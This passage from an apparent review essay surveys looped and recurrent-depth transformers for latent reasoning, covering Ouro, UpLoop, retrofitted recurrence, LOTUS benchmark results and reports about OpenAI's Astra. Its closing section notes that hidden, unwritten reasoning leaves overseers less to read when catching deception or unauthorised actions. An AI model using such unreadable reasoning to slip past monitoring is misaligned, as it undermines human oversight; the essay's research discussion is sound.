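It is less clear whether the loops carry out successive steps of reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's internal states to see whether intermediate results appeared before final answers. It found little evidence that they did, and the decoded content changed abruptly from one layer of the block to the next. Extra computation can evidently improve answers without forming a readable sequence of steps.

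In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models on much more text. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and the Ouro project page lists 7.7 trillion training tokens, not far below the 9 trillion for Llama 3.2. They report that the Ouro models match leading models with up to 12 billion parameters across a wide range of benchmarks. Based on controlled experiments, they attribute the advantage to using knowledge better rather than storing more of it.

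Ouro shows that recurrence can work in a very heavily pretrained model if it is part of the pretraining. It doesn't show that loops can replace written reasoning, because the models also learned to write out their steps. Their later training stages included 1.4 trillion tokens of data with chains of thought, as well as fine-tuning on reasoning. The larger models in the comparison may also have learned from worse data.

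Two later projects used closer controls. One of them, *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026), trained a looped and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on the same 100 billion tokens. Both use about 1.3 billion parameters per token. The looped model has fewer parameters in total (11.9 billion, compared with 14.5 billion) but reached a lower validation loss (1.784, compared with 1.810). It also did better on 18 of 20 sets of unseen text.

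In *UpLoop*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the training computation as well. They started with a shallow model, deepened it by copying layers, and used the computation this saved to loop the middle layers later in training. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model averaged 27.52 over 22 tasks, compared with 22.99 for an ordinary model with the same final size, training tokens and training computation.

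Liang and colleagues start looping partway through training, so a model evidently doesn't need to loop from the first token to benefit. But their baseline never loops, so their result doesn't show whether looping from the beginning would have worked better.

### Converting models that have already finished pretraining

In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama 3.2 1B, each with about a billion parameters, into recurrent models. They used each model's early layers for the prelude and its later layers for the recurrent block and coda, discarding some layers in between. TinyLlama kept 16 of its 22 layers, or about 73% of its parameters excluding embeddings.

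An experiment by McLeish and colleagues bears directly on whether pretraining makes recurrence harder to learn. They built two looped models with the same eight-layer design, one starting from Llama's pretrained layers and the other from random parameters. They then trained both on about 120 billion tokens of educational web text with an average of 32 loops. The pretrained model had a higher loss at first, but its loss then fell below the randomly initialized model's and stayed there. After 1,000 training steps, the pretrained model already scored higher on HellaSwag when it ran more loops, while the randomly initialized model scored barely above chance.

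By extrapolating the two loss curves, McLeish and colleagues estimate that the random start would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

So Llama was better prepared for recurrence after trillions of tokens of ordinary pretraining than with randomly initialized weights. Whatever difficulty pretraining without recurrence creates, the knowledge in the layers outweighs it. This does not refute the pretraining explanation, which is about adding recurrence early rather than late, given similar amounts of training. The randomly initialized model had not been trained on any text, so it was behind in everything, not only in using loops.

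All three converted models also beat their parents on GSM8k and MATH when both received the same amount of further training computation on mathematical text. They did so with fewer parameters. McLeish and colleagues recommend two precautions:

- **A gradual increase in loops.** Raising the average number of loops steadily to 32 gave a lower loss for the same computation than using 32 from the beginning.
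- **A healing period.** Because the conversion removes layers, the model first trains on general text similar to its pretraining data, and only then on mathematics.

The gradual increase is a curriculum, like Coconut's, but each stage adds computation to the same task and never removes text that the model has learned to write. This may be why a curriculum works well on Llama 3.2 1B here, while Coconut and iCoT both did badly on that model.

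The choice of optimizer also mattered. One run with AdamW, the usual optimizer, broke down completely, while Muon, a newer one, was stable. The choice made little difference to the ordinary TinyLlama, so a recurrent model can evidently fail under settings that suit the model it was built from. Unsuitable settings could also explain at least some of the poor results with other latent methods on Llama.

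*Closing the Loop* (2026) converts Qwen3-1.7B-Base by running its entire stack of layers three times, using less than 1% of the computation that went into pretraining. This is the case where mismatch should be worst. When the output simply went back in at the bottom, the second and third passes ended up predicting text slightly worse than the first. The remedy was to blend the original embedding back in before each further pass:

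    next input = w e + (1 − w) h

Here w is a single trained number that starts at 0.99 in the recommended version. The weight on h is small, but hidden states often have much larger magnitudes than embeddings, so they can contribute more than 1%. With this change and the same data and random seed, the later passes became better than the first, with a loss about 0.02 lower, which makes the correct token about 2% more probable on average.

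The blend could help because it is more like the input the bottom layer was trained on, or because it includes the identity of the current word. A second test favours familiarity, or at least ease of training, as the explanation. A learned projection received both the embedding and the hidden state, so it had the same information as the blend, yet the last pass still did no better than the first. The effects are small, but this is one of the few experiments that changes only how familiar the input is and finds that familiarity helps a pretrained model.

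Other work on conversion also treats the mismatch as a central problem. *UpLoop: Upcycling Large Language Models with Gated Loop* (2026), which is separate from Liang and colleagues' project, argues that returning late states to the first layer causes a severe mismatch. It loops individual layers instead, so each state returns close to where it came from. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) focuses on making the vectors that re-enter a block resemble those it received before.

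Looping can also help without much special treatment. Huang, Gu and colleagues ran all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B three times, feeding the output directly back into the first layer. GSM8k accuracy rose from 49.3% to 51.0%, a gain of less than one standard error, and MATH-500 accuracy stayed at 36.2%. With guidance from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the looped model scored 1.5 and 1.8 points higher than the ordinary one on the two benchmarks. The mismatch evidently didn't ruin the model, but feedback from the previous position helped more and was much faster to run.

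### Looped reasoning without written steps

All these conversions keep the written reasoning. In June 2026, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* introduced LOTUS, a method that removes it. LOTUS fine-tunes an already pretrained model on GSM8k-Aug, and the paper compares the method with CoT-SFT at three model sizes.

LOTUS places a fixed number of trainable vectors E after the question. The Llama models have 150 of them, in six blocks of 25. The whole model f then processes all the positions together, repeatedly:

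    h^(0) = f(E)
    h^(t) = f(E + h^(t−1))     for t = 1, ..., 6

After the last loop, the output layer has to predict one written step from each block. In the lawn problem, the third block's vectors should decode to 12 / 4 = 3. The model is trained on every token of every step at once, along with the usual loss on the answer. At test time, it uses the vectors from the final loop to write only the answer, without decoding them into text.

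| GSM8k accuracy (%) | No-CoT | LOTUS | CoT-SFT | Gain (points) | Share of CoT kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 44.1 ± 0.7 | 42.7 | 25.0 | 103% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 57.3 ± 0.2 | 58.4 | 28.5 | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 70.0 ± 0.9 | 71.5 | 31.7 | 98% |

The gain over no-CoT grows with each larger model, the opposite of Coconut's pattern. On the 3B model, LOTUS scores almost 8 points higher than SIM-CoT. The two baselines' scores are identical to those of Wei and colleagues, so they probably come from that paper. Other groups found similar CoT-SFT scores at 3B, so the small remaining gap to CoT-SFT is unlikely to come from a weak baseline.

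The LOTUS result is the strongest evidence against the idea that heavy pretraining on words prevents latent reasoning. The Llama models had no recurrence in pretraining, and LOTUS feeds hidden states from the top of the network back into the bottom, where the mismatch between hidden states and word embeddings should be greatest. It adds trainable vectors to those states but doesn't replace them with mixtures of word embeddings. So Meta's pretraining can't have made Coconut's and CODI's losses at 3B unavoidable.

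Performance depended heavily on the number of loops, with separate 3B models trained with two, four and six loops scoring 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. The two-loop model did far worse than answering directly. Removing all loss on the written steps had a smaller effect, lowering the six-loop model's score by 6.7 points to 63.3%, which was still slightly above SIM-CoT.

LOTUS also works on these problems when the training solutions are longer, written in full sentences instead of equations. The 3B model then scores 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for CoT-SFT, and its reasoning phase takes 141 milliseconds instead of 964. With equations, LOTUS takes 181 milliseconds per problem in total, compared with 384 for CoT-SFT.

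LOTUS saves time but not computation. It processes 150 positions in every loop, while a symbolic solution averages about 20 tokens. It is faster because a GPU can handle all 150 positions at once. LOTUS solves an easier problem than Coconut, which has to fit each step into one or two vectors. LOTUS has room for every token of the solution and a target for each one, so it learns something close to drafting the whole solution in parallel. On test problems, the most probable token at a position matches the reference solution 71% of the time.

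The paper reports that the 3B LOTUS model outperforms CoT-SFT on unfamiliar problems, averaging 63.9% against 62.1% across GSM-Hard, MultiArith and SVAMP. Most of this lead comes from SVAMP, where LOTUS scores 75.7% and the CoT-SFT baseline 71.0%. But Li and colleagues got 78.0% on SVAMP with CoT-SFT, which would raise the baseline's average to 64.4%, above LOTUS's. On GSM-Hard, LOTUS is a point behind the baseline. It is safer to conclude that LOTUS roughly matches written reasoning under this mild shift in test data than that it outperforms it.

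The six blocks are enough for about 99% of GSM8k problems. The experiments don't include MATH, where other latent methods reached at most about half of CoT accuracy in most tests.

### The reports about OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of its development. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as replying that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. If his figure counts layers in sequence, Astra could make at most about one extra pass through a stack as deep as GPT-4's, while Huginn repeats its block 32 times on average.

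Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI promised more details about Astra's architecture later. On 9 September, after the model's release, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

The reports were contentious because developers and outside evaluators read models' written reasoning to catch deception and unauthorised actions, and a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down leaves them less to read. Even if the reports are correct, they don't show that Coconut-style retraining scales, because recurrent depth repeats layers at each position, whereas Coconut trains a pretrained model to replace its written steps with continuous thoughts.
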